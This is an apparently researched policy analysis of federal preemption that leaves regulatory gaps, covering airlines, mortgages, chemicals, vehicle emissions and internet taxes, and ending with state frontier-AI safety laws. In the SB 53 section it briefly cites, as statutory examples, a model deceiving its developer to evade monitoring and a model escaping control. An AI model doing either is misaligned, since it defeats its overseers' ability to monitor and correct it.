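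These arguments support uniformity, which a federal standard would provide as well as having no rule would. Congress replaced Vermont's law with a federal labeling requirement, although a much weaker one. Justifying an industry with no rule from either government requires showing that regulation itself does more harm than good, either because competition protects customers better or because the costs of any rule would exceed its benefits.

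Airline fares are the best example. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between which states and what they could charge. It never admitted a new major airline. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less than CAB fares for trips of similar length. Congress could therefore compare the two before it acted.

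The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares. Kreindler's *History of Preemption in Aviation* quotes the Act's aim of a system that "relies on competitive market forces to determine the quality, variety and price" of air service. The Act also barred state laws about airline rates, routes and services, which kept states from bringing back the controls that Congress was removing. It left federal safety regulation in place.

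The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travelers, in 1977 dollars, through lower fares and more frequent flights. Fares had been falling before 1978 as jets replaced older planes, so simply comparing fares before and after would exaggerate the gain. Alfred Kahn, who had run the CAB and favored deregulation, adjusted for that trend and put fares 10 to 18 percent below what the old rules would have produced. GAO reported in 2006 that the median fare had fallen almost 40 percent since 1980 after inflation, with smaller declines on short and lightly traveled routes.

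Most of this gain came from ending the federal controls. The preemption clause helped only to the extent that states would otherwise have imposed their own, and nobody has measured how many would have. A state could plausibly have tried to protect a local airline or keep a small city's service, and its limits on a flight would have affected passengers at the other end. That was a good reason to preempt state control of fares and routes, but the clause's wording covered more than that.

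### What the airline clause cost passengers

In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines telling airlines to include surcharges and taxes in their advertised fares instead of disclosing them in small print. The guidelines explained how existing state laws against deceptive advertising applied to airlines. When Texas and other states threatened to sue, the airlines sued in federal court.

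The Supreme Court ruled five to three for the airlines in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The Act preempted state laws "relating to" rates, and Justice Scalia read those words broadly. He reasoned that restrictions on advertising make it harder for airlines to compete on price and so affect fares. Justice Stevens, in dissent, saw no sign that Congress, in ending price controls, had meant to stop states from policing false advertising.

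Scalia noted that airlines were not free to lie, because the Department of Transportation could still act against deceptive practices. The department had inherited this power when Congress abolished the CAB at the end of 1984, according to *Fly to London for $298*, Blacker's history of the dispute over fare advertising. But passengers cannot sue under the federal provision, so enforcement passed from the attorneys general of fifty states to one federal department with many other duties. The department required airlines to include their own surcharges in advertised fares but let them list many government taxes and fees separately. It did not require advertised fares to show the full price until January 2012, almost 25 years after the states' guidelines.

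The word "services" in the clause caused a longer gap. On January 2, 1999, a snowstorm stranded Northwest Airlines planes on the taxiways in Detroit. *Legal Turbulence* (Rosenthal 2002) describes passengers waiting up to eleven hours with too little food and overflowing toilets, and argues that the Court had misread the clause in a way that harmed passengers. After similar delays at New York's Kennedy airport in 2007, New York required airlines to provide food, water, working toilets and fresh air to passengers kept on the ground for more than three hours. A federal appeals court struck down the law in March 2008 because it related to airline service. The federal government had no comparable rule until April 2010, when the Department of Transportation began requiring airlines to provide food and water and, in most cases, to let passengers off domestic flights within three hours.

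For those two years, federal law prevented New York from protecting stranded passengers and offered no equivalent protection. Competition was a poor substitute because passengers cannot switch airlines while stuck on a taxiway. The economic case for deregulation depends on customers being able to compare prices and choose, so it is weak for conditions on a grounded plane. It arguably supports state action against misleading prices, since deceptive fares weaken competition.

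### When do scholars think a gap is justified?

Nash (2010) argues in *Null Preemption* that gaps are justified only in narrow circumstances. He starts from the states' power to protect their own people. When a state wants to regulate something the federal government has left alone, the two usually disagree about whether regulation is worthwhile, and a federal preference for less regulation is not enough to override the state. Nash accepts a gap mainly where state rules would impose costs on other states and a national rule would also cost more than it is worth.

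Airline fares fit these conditions fairly well. A state that controlled the price of a flight to another state would affect people in both, and Congress had good evidence that federal price control was harmful. State mortgage laws fit poorly because they mainly affect loans on homes within the state. They raise costs for lenders that operate in several states, but so do most state laws, and if that were enough, Nash's exception would cover almost any national industry.

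Nash also warns against "back door" preemption, in which an agency creates a gap without a clear instruction from Congress. He thinks even people who generally support agency preemption should be wary of this kind. Rubenstein (2012) objects to agency preemption more broadly, because it avoids the political and procedural hurdles a bill faces in Congress, where the states have representatives. That objection applies to the OCC in 2004 but not to the airline clause, which Congress wrote.

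*Nothing is Real* (Glicksman 2007) proposes stricter limits, especially for judges. Without federal regulation, courts could never infer that federal law occupies a whole field because state law conflicts with federal policy. They could find other implied preemption only if Congress had explicitly given an agency the power to preempt and the agency had used it clearly and persuasively. An agency without jurisdiction over an activity could never block state regulation of it, and judges would not defer to an agency's view of how much state law a statute displaces. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on Charter's internet calls would fail this test because it rested on a general policy rather than an FCC decision.

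Glicksman is more permissive toward Congress. He would let it block state rules without replacing them if state regulation would inappropriately harm other states, or if the absence of all regulation would serve federal policy best. The second exception is too easy to satisfy, since anyone who favors deregulation believes it serves federal policy best. Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, offer a better test, which presumes that states keep their authority unless their incentives are distorted, as when a state can gain from an activity while its neighbors bear the harm. A state that protects its residents more than the federal government does will rarely have such incentives.

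Some writers worry more about bad state laws than about gaps. An essay on *Watters* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, calls the growth of state consumer protection law a threat to liberty and prosperity, and presents the case as a hard choice between "federalism and freedom". On this view, a gap is useful because it stops states from passing harmful laws. The argument is reasonable where there is evidence that the laws do harm, as there was for airline price controls. The mortgage evidence suggests the opposite for refinancing, where state laws were strongest.

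### Congress usually puts something in place of state law

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, surveys how Congress treated earlier technologies. It finds that Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, federal officials already had the power to set national limits. When it overrode state rules on nutrition labels, it wrote strict federal rules and let the states enforce them. The survey covers only selected examples, and the derivatives law of 2000 shows that exceptions can be large.

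The survey also explains why replacement is common. Companies tend to accept a federal rule when they fear a growing number of state rules more, and their support makes compromise possible in Congress. *Against Preemption* (Hills 2007) argues that if judges refuse to infer preemption from unclear statutes, companies that want relief from state law have to ask Congress for it, and Congress then has to debate what the national rule should be. Companies have less reason to ask when a gap already frees them from state law. National banks that had escaped state lending laws had little reason to support a strong federal one, and Congress did not pass a broad mortgage law until after the crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also limited the OCC's power to preempt.

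The Constitution does not always require Congress to replace the state laws it bars with federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy*, the 2018 sports betting decision, to mean that Congress may bar state laws only as part of a scheme that regulates private conduct. But the Court in *Murphy* treated the airline clause as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to operate without state regulation of their prices.

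### How to tell a decision from neglect

A deliberate choice not to regulate should come with a stated finding that regulation would do more harm than good, and with evidence that others can check. It should be limited to a specific subject, so that an argument about prices isn't also used to remove protection against fraud. It should have a review date, because the finding may stop being true.

| Industry | Stated finding | Bounded subject | Date for review |
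|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity options, 1974 | None that the states' rules were harmful | No, all options under the CFTC | One year for the CFTC to choose its rules, which it could extend |
| Airline fares, 1978 | Yes, that competition would serve travelers better | Yes for safety, but courts extended "rates" and "services" | None |
| Mortgage lending, 2004 | Yes, that state laws impaired banks and that national banks were rarely predatory | No, nearly all terms of credit | None |
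| Internet calls, 2004 | Yes, that state telephone rules conflicted with federal policy | Mostly, with fraud and tax law left aside | None, and the FCC never finished its broader proceeding |

Mortgage lending shows why an agency that states a finding should also have to review it. In 2004 the OCC could reasonably say that national banks made few of the worst loans. But the exemption from state law changed how national banks behaved and gave subprime lenders a reason to join them. By 2007 the share of high-cost loans outside state law had almost tripled in states with strong laws, and no provision required the OCC to check whether its finding still held.

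Judges can make the problem worse. *Obsolescent Preemption*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes courts that keep enforcing or even extend preemption after Congress has changed the statutory scheme behind it. The airline preemption clause, part of a plan to end price controls, still limits state protection for passengers almost fifty years later.

A deadline also has to have consequences. The FAA was about nine years late with its proposal on drones near refineries and similar sites, and the CFTC could extend its own deadline for option rules. In both cases, the limits on the states stayed in place in the meantime.

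## Which statutory designs keep the gap from opening?

The CFTC and the FAA faced few consequences for their delays, on option rules and refineries respectively, and the limits on the states stayed in place. Congress has written other statutes so that delay has consequences. Some leave states free to regulate until a federal standard exists, and some restore state authority on a fixed date. Others impose a strict default rule on the industry until the agency writes its own. These designs differ mainly in who has to act before the public gets any protection.

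### A bar that waits for a federal standard

A standard-in-effect clause excludes states only while a federal standard is in force. Section 18(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (*State jurisdiction and plans* in the U.S. Code) leaves a state free to act on any job safety issue for which "no standard is in effect". When an employer challenges a state rule, the court asks whether the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes the federal standards, has one on the same issue. If it doesn't, the state rule stands without any federal action. If it does, a state that wants to regulate the issue must submit a plan with standards at least as effective as OSHA's. Twenty-one states have approved plans that cover private employers.

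Colorado has no OSHA-approved state plan, but in 2022 it began requiring farm employers to provide shade, drinking water and, on very hot days, extra rest breaks. It could do this because OSHA had no standard on heat.

States have much less room to regulate once OSHA issues a standard. Illinois required people who worked with hazardous waste to have a state license, which took training and an exam. OSHA then issued its own training standard for these workers, and a trade association of waste companies sued. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Illinois could not add to the federal standard without an approved plan, even though the state also meant its laws to protect people living near waste sites.

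A thin or outdated federal standard excludes the states as fully as a good one. OSHA adopted most of its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals in 1971, from lists dating from the 1960s. It tried to update hundreds of them in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out the update in 1992. The old limits still prevent states without an OSHA-approved plan from setting stricter ones for private employers.

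The Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 has a narrower trigger, barring a state from having a different standard only while a federal one is in effect for "the same aspect of performance" of a vehicle. In 1969 a federal appeals court let New York and Vermont keep an extra Chrysler headlamp, the "Super Lite", off their roads despite a federal lighting standard. The judges read the phrase narrowly and found that the standard did not deal with the states' concerns. The clause also helped the plaintiffs who sued over truck brakes in *Freightliner*, and it left California free to require permits for self-driving car tests from 2014, when no federal standard dealt with how well a computer drives.

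The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 lets states regulate until the Secretary of Transportation issues a rule "covering the subject matter" of the state's requirement. The Supreme Court has read "covering" to include some very minimal rules. In *Norfolk Southern v. Shanklin* (2000), a train killed a driver at a Tennessee crossing marked only with reflective X-shaped signs. A federal program that gave many crossings minimum protection had paid for the signs. The driver's widow argued under state law that the crossing needed more. The Court held that the federal funding rules covered the subject, whether or not any federal official had judged the signs adequate for that crossing.

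The Federal Railroad Administration later tried to exclude the states without having a rule. It proposed a rule on the size of train crews in 2016, withdrew it in 2019, and declared that the withdrawal displaced state laws requiring two-person crews. The Ninth Circuit threw out the order in 2021, partly because the agency had never told the public it was considering preemption. In 2024 the agency adopted a rule requiring two people on most trains.

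Drafters can limit the damage from thin rules by defining the subject of each federal standard narrowly, as the Vehicle Safety Act does. They can also allow stricter state rules in some cases, as the railroad law does for an "essentially local" hazard if the rules are compatible with federal law and do not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

### A pause that ends on a deadline

Companies object that a standard-in-effect clause exposes them to new state laws while the federal agency is still working on a rule. Congress addressed that objection in 2016 by amending the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. Section 18(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, stops states from adopting new restrictions while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies a chemical, but only for a limited time.

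After EPA designates a chemical as high priority, it has three years to publish a risk evaluation and can extend that deadline by six months. It first publishes the scope of the evaluation, which lists the hazards and uses it will examine. From that day, no state may adopt a new restriction on those uses until EPA publishes the evaluation or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group, estimated that this pause could last at most two and a half to three and a half years. It also noted that states have at least a year to act between EPA's first naming of a chemical and the start of the pause. A law adopted in that period stays in force during the review.

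A state can also apply for a waiver during the pause. EPA must grant it if the state has a concern based on peer-reviewed science, and if its law would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a violation of federal law. EPA must also grant it if the state passed or proposed its restriction early in the federal process. EPA cannot block an application by ignoring it, because an application left undecided after 110 days is approved automatically 10 days later. Nobody can challenge the automatic approval in court.

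The time limit mattered almost at once. EPA published the scope of its reviews of a group of high-priority chemicals in August 2020 and then missed its deadlines. According to Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026), states became free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. If Congress had written an open-ended bar, as it did for commodity options, the states would still have to wait for EPA to act.

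EPA's record shows why the time limit was needed. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had finished the first step of its first ten reviews on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. In December 2024, EPA designated five more chemicals as high priority. The law required final scopes for them by June 2025, but by June 2026 the agency had published only one draft scope, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The pause on state action cannot begin without a final scope, and its time limit runs from the designation, so the delay has left states free to act for longer and will shorten any pause that follows.

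This design prevents a gap in legal authority, but it does not ensure that anyone writes a rule. Few states have used their freedom to regulate chemicals. A state needs toxicologists and lawyers to do so, and it may spend years on a rule that will not last, because a final EPA rule displaces most state restrictions on the same uses when it takes effect, unless the state adopted them before April 22, 2016.

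Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law, blames its poor results on its implementation, especially funding, according to Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). EPA also attributes its missed deadlines mainly to a lack of resources. That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to have the time limit, because a bar that ends on a fixed date protects the states whether politics or understaffing causes the delay.

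The law does allow one permanent gap. If EPA completes a risk evaluation and determines that a chemical presents no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict the uses it examined, even though no federal rule restricts them. In that case, EPA has deliberately chosen to leave an activity unregulated and has published a finding of limited scope. The statute does not require EPA to revisit the finding.

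### A default rule if the agency is late

Congress can also write the rule itself and let the agency replace it. In 1984 it amended the main federal law on hazardous waste because many members thought EPA had been too slow to keep untreated waste out of landfills. The amendments set deadlines for EPA to issue treatment standards and included what lawyers call "hammers", provisions that specified what would happen if EPA missed them.

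The strength of the default made a difference. Congress split most of the listed wastes into three groups, with deadlines in 1988, 1989 and 1990. If EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could keep burying the waste in landfills that met certain technical requirements, as long as they first certified that no practical treatment existed. EPA left many wastes in those groups without standards. If it missed the last deadline, May 8, 1990, burying any listed waste that still had no treatment standard would become illegal. EPA finished its rule for the remaining wastes that day.

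A strict default changes which side benefits from delay. Manufacturers and landfill companies, which might otherwise have welcomed a late rule, needed EPA to finish. But a rushed agency can write a bad rule. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit threw out parts of EPA's 1990 rule, finding that some of the treatment it allowed did not deal with the toxic substances in the waste.

Federal waste law lets states set stricter rules, so the 1984 defaults were not meant to close a regulatory gap. The Clean Air Act has a default that relies on the states. Under the 1990 amendments, if EPA is more than 18 months late with a standard for an industry's toxic emissions, each large plant in that industry must apply for a permit. The permitting agency, usually the state's, then sets the plant's limits case by case. EPA missed the 2000 deadline for dozens of industries. It let plants file a short first application in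 2002 and postponed the detailed ones, which gave it time to finish most of the standards before states had to set limits.

An agency can soften a default if it controls the paperwork, and Congress can postpone one. Congress must also know enough about a subject to write a workable default in advance. This was possible for waste burial, and for asbestos in schools, where the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2023) includes requirements that apply if EPA fails to issue rules. Writing one is harder for a product that changes every few months.

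### Waivers and the end of California's car rules

A waiver keeps the federal ban in place but lets a state ask for an exception. The best-known example is in the Clean Air Act, where section 209(a) forbids states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new cars. Section 209(b) requires EPA to waive the ban for California unless it finds that the state acted arbitrarily, does not need its own standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, or has set standards inconsistent with the federal program. States that copy California must adopt identical standards, as Stevens (2026) explained to Vermont legislators in *Update on EPA's Endangerment Finding*.

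California got this exception because it had begun controlling air pollution about a decade before the federal government, as Judge Beryl Howell recounted in *California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA has granted it more than 75 waivers under presidents of both parties, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026). For decades the design let California set stricter standards while carmakers faced two sets of standards instead of fifty. It failed briefly in 2008, when EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gases, and it has been under much heavier pressure since 2025.

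Congress acted first, using the Congressional Review Act. That law lets both houses cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority and forbids the agency to issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. EPA sent Congress three waivers that the Biden administration had granted, for electric cars, electric trucks and truck engines that emit less nitrogen oxide. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian concluded that the waivers were not rules, so the Act did not apply. Congress canceled them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025.

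California and ten other states sued the same day. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's application, not a rule. The case faces a serious obstacle because the Act limits what courts may review. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reported that at a February 2026 hearing, the judge said some claims faced "a significant challenge".

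EPA then tried the same method on older waivers. In June 2026 it relabeled four of them as rules and sent them to Congress, and in July it relabeled two more. Success would have indefinitely barred California from regulating tailpipe emissions, whoever was president, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026). On September 2, Howell (2026) ordered EPA not to treat the waivers as rules. EPA said it was considering an appeal (Inside Climate News, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

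In February 2026 EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles and the 2009 finding on which they rested. EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no authority to set vehicle standards to address climate change (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the Supreme Court rejected much the same reading in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Challenges to the repeal went to the D.C. Circuit.

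EPA maintains that states cannot regulate vehicle greenhouse gas emissions even if EPA itself cannot. In its final rule, the agency says section 209(a) "continues to apply by its own force" whether or not there is a federal standard, as JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* reports. According to an earlier analysis, *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* (Engels, Kranz and Mergen, 2025), one of the agency's reasons is that it keeps its power over pollution that does harm locally or regionally, and a gas it controls on that ground may also warm the climate.

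Some lawyers disagree, suggesting in E&E News' *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback* that states could now write greenhouse-gas rules for cars without a waiver because the federal authority that had kept them out is gone. Their argument resembles the one that defeated the FCC in *Mozilla*, where the agency could not keep states from regulating broadband after giving up its own power to do so. But the FCC was trying to create its own bar on state rules, while Congress wrote the bar in section 209(a), and the text of that section does not depend on a federal standard. EPA has the better argument from the text. The states' best reply is that the two sections should be read together, so if greenhouse gases fall outside EPA's power over vehicle emissions, they also fall outside the ban on state standards for those emissions.

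The federal government's arguments in other lawsuits make its position awkward. In suits against New York and Vermont, which want oil and gas companies to pay for climate damage, the Justice Department has argued that the Clean Air Act's comprehensive regulation of greenhouse gases displaces state law. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* describes New York's objection that this argument is inconsistent with the repeal of the endangerment finding.

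Even if the states won on section 209(a), carmakers could invoke a 1975 federal statute that bars state laws "related to" fuel economy while a federal fuel economy standard is in effect. The Justice Department has sued California under that statute. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for violating the federal standard to zero. So a standard with no penalty for violations could still block state laws, an extreme case of a weak rule with broad preemptive effect.

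A waiver is a weak safeguard because states can't regulate until the agency consents. EPA must grant a California waiver unless it makes one of the listed findings, but the statute sets no deadline and doesn't approve requests automatically. A president who opposes state regulation can have the agency refuse, delay or revoke a waiver. The chemicals law partly fixes this by approving a waiver request automatically if the agency doesn't decide within 110 days.

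### Sunsets that Congress keeps extending

A sunset ends the federal bar on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities for three years from taxing internet access or imposing taxes that discriminated against online sales. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress meant to use the three years to study the question and created a 19-member commission to recommend a longer-term policy. The commission reported in April 2000 without the two-thirds majority that the law required for formal recommendations.

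Congress renewed the bar in 2001 without the agreed policy it had been waiting for. The bar lapsed in November 2003, but Congress restored it retroactively a year later. Congress renewed it again in 2007, then several times for short periods in 2014 and 2015. In February 2016 Congress made the bar permanent in a law mostly about customs enforcement. States with older taxes had to stop collecting them in mid-2020.

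Political incentives favored renewal each time the bar was due to expire. If it had lapsed for good, customers might have seen a new tax on their internet bills and blamed Congress. Internet companies had a strong interest in lobbying, while the states' lost revenue was harder for voters to notice. Congress could also attach renewal to a bill that members had to pass for other reasons.

The permanent bar may still have been good policy. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) cites it as an example of justified deregulation because it covered a narrow, well-understood kind of state law and reflected a specific decision by Congress. Bullock favors sunsets for federal limits on state AI laws, preferring two years to three because the technology changes quickly. He also warns that an early bar reduces the pressure on Congress to write a federal rule. Congress extended its temporary bar on internet taxes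 for 17 years, which supports that warning.

Sunsets sometimes work, as the end of California's ban on regulating internet calls shows. But a date alone only gives legislators a chance to decide again. A sunset is stronger if the ban can continue only after an agency publishes a standard or a finding, because renewal then requires some evidence.

### Limits on how an agency may preempt

After the OCC exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in 2004, Congress restricted how the agency can preempt state consumer finance laws in section 1044 of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010). The OCC may preempt such a law if the law "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers, a test from the 1996 Supreme Court case *Barnett Bank v. Nelson*. The OCC must decide case by case, looking at a particular state law or at laws with equivalent terms. Before treating other states' laws as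 equivalent, it must consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It must support each decision with substantial evidence and review it at least every five years.

The statute also provides that federal banking law does not occupy the field, and it requires judges to weigh the OCC's opinion by the quality of its reasoning. It ended the immunity the Supreme Court had recognized in *Watters* for banks' state-chartered subsidiaries.

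These limits had less effect than their wording suggests. In 2011 the OCC dropped the broadest phrase from its 2004 rules but kept most of the list of preempted state laws. The Treasury Department's general counsel objected that the OCC's proposal did not follow the new standard. The OCC said its existing rules were consistent with *Barnett*, so it did not have to justify them again law by law.

The Supreme Court took the standard more seriously in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on escrow accounts, which hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance. An appeals court had found the law preempted because the law exercised control over a bank power. The justices unanimously sent the case back and told judges to compare each state law with those in the Court's earlier banking cases. They did not adopt a simple rule for either side.

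In December 2025 the OCC used the Dodd-Frank procedure to propose a finding that federal law preempts New York's escrow law and similar laws elsewhere. It also proposed a rule that would let banks decide what interest, if any, to pay on escrow accounts. Dodd-Frank made the OCC identify the state laws and explain its reasoning, which is an improvement on its blanket rule of 2004. But the procedure did not require a federal replacement for those laws. If the finding stands, a homeowner whose loan is with a national bank will have no right to interest under state or federal law.

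Procedural limits are suited to restraining an agency that wants to preempt state law by rule. They do not change a statute that already excludes the states, as in commodities, and they do not stop companies from making the same preemption arguments in court.

### Suing an agency that is late

If an agency misses a deadline, people harmed by the delay can ask a court to order it to act. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, tells judges to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this remedy to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. A general complaint that an agency is neglecting an industry will fail, and so will a suit over a rule that the agency may write but does not have to. Nobody could have used this remedy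 to make the CFTC finish its rule on event contracts, because no statute required one.

Judges also hesitate to order an agency to act when its duty is clear. Many courts use six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 D.C. Circuit decision, including whether Congress set a timetable, whether human health is at stake, and how an order would affect the agency's other work. The last factor often decides the case. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Food and Drug Administration had badly missed its 180-day deadline for reviewing generic drugs, but it refused to order faster action for one manufacturer because that would have moved the company ahead of others in the queue without reducing the total delay. The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, has held that judges must enforce a firm deadline set by Congress.

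Courts have good reasons for this reluctance. A judge cannot give an agency more money or staff, and one lawsuit can pull scientists away from a more dangerous problem. As a result, though, the remedy is weakest against an agency that Congress has underfunded, and underfunding is a common cause of delay.

Courts have ordered agencies to act after long delays that put people's health at risk. OSHA received a petition in 1993 to lower its limit for hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that causes lung cancer. It agreed that the limit was too high but did not replace it. In December 2002, a federal appeals court ordered OSHA to act, and the agency issued the new limit in 2006, almost 13 years after the petition.

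A suit can also end in a settlement with deadlines that a judge enforces. One such consent decree requires EPA to finish eleven chemical risk evaluations in 2026, and by late June it had completed one, according to Beveridge & Diamond. EPA has asked the court for extensions before. In April 2026 an asbestos group sued because EPA had not proposed a rule that was due in December 2025. Two months later EPA announced that it would propose the rule by June 2027, citing its statutory power to extend the deadline.

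In a lawsuit over agency inaction, judges can order the agency to finish a rule, but they rarely dictate its content and almost never order the agency to enforce an existing rule. States that are barred from regulating until the agency acts remain barred while the case proceeds. Chemicals law is unusual because the deadline that gives grounds for the lawsuit also ends the pause on state regulation.

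### How the designs compare

Two other tools from the earlier cases let states act, but only within limits that federal law sets. Labor law allows cession, in which an agency hands cases to the states, and commodities law lets state officials enforce the federal statute. The standard-in-effect clause is the only design in the table that keeps states in charge from the start without anyone having to act. A pause with a deadline comes close, and it also gives companies a period of certainty.

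| Design | What triggers it | Who must act | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-in-effect clause | A federal standard takes effect, which ends state power | Nobody, until the agency writes a standard | A thin or old standard excludes the states |
| Pause with a deadline | The agency starts a review; the pause ends with the review or the deadline | Nobody, for the pause to end | States may lack the staff or incentive to use their power |
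| Default rule | The agency misses its deadline | Congress, by writing the default in advance | Rushed rules, postponement, a default that is too weak or too crude |
| Waiver | A state applies | The state, then the agency | Refusal, delay or revocation |
| Sunset | A date passes | Nobody, for the bar to end | Congress renews the bar without new evidence |
| Limits on agency preemption | The agency tries to override a state law | The agency, by making findings | No federal replacement, and no effect on bars that Congress wrote |
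| Suit to compel a rule | The agency breaks a specific legal duty | A plaintiff with a stake in the rule, then a judge | Years of delay, and no remedy if the rule is optional |
| Cession | The agency agrees to give up cases | The agency and the state | The agency never agrees |
| State enforcement of federal law | Someone violates a federal statute or rule | State officials | Nothing to enforce where no federal rule exists |

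## Can any federal agency block state frontier AI laws today?

Probably no federal agency can block state frontier AI laws today. Congress has not made any agency the only regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or barred states from regulating it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to challenge or displace state AI laws. A year later, none of them has a binding public rule that could do so.

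The federal government has acted on frontier models in other ways, through voluntary testing, an export control order and an agreement with six companies. Those actions give companies some weak arguments for preemption. If a court accepted one, developers would no longer have to meet the state duties, even though no federal rule replaces them.

### What the three state laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It is a milder successor to a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom argued in his signing statement that California could shape AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

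The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reprints, covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

These duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

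A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

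Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of its text with language from California's law. The act now covers the same models as California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and the state office that receives the reports may add reporting requirements by rule (Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026)).

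Illinois also followed California's model, but it is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied, and must publish a redacted copy of the report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
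|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
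| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's law is the only one of the three in force until January.

Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws differ. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. The second description fits better for now, because a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest and can write one framework for every state. Audits are the main additional burden. This weakens the claim that frontier developers face fifty conflicting sets of rules, although more states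 could still add their own.

### When the states would accept a federal standard

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It doesn't have to require reports to California. Developers must notify the office before using it.

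The developer then complies with the state's reporting section to the extent it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. The state can therefore penalize a company for failing to follow federal guidance that would otherwise not be binding.

This works much like a standard-in-effect clause, but California decides whether the federal standard is good enough. A weak federal rule would not qualify, so it could not exclude the state the way old chemical exposure limits do under federal job safety law. If the federal standard later falls short, the office must revoke its approval, and the state's own duty returns. There could be a short gap first, because a developer keeps the benefit of the federal standard until the office revokes its approval.

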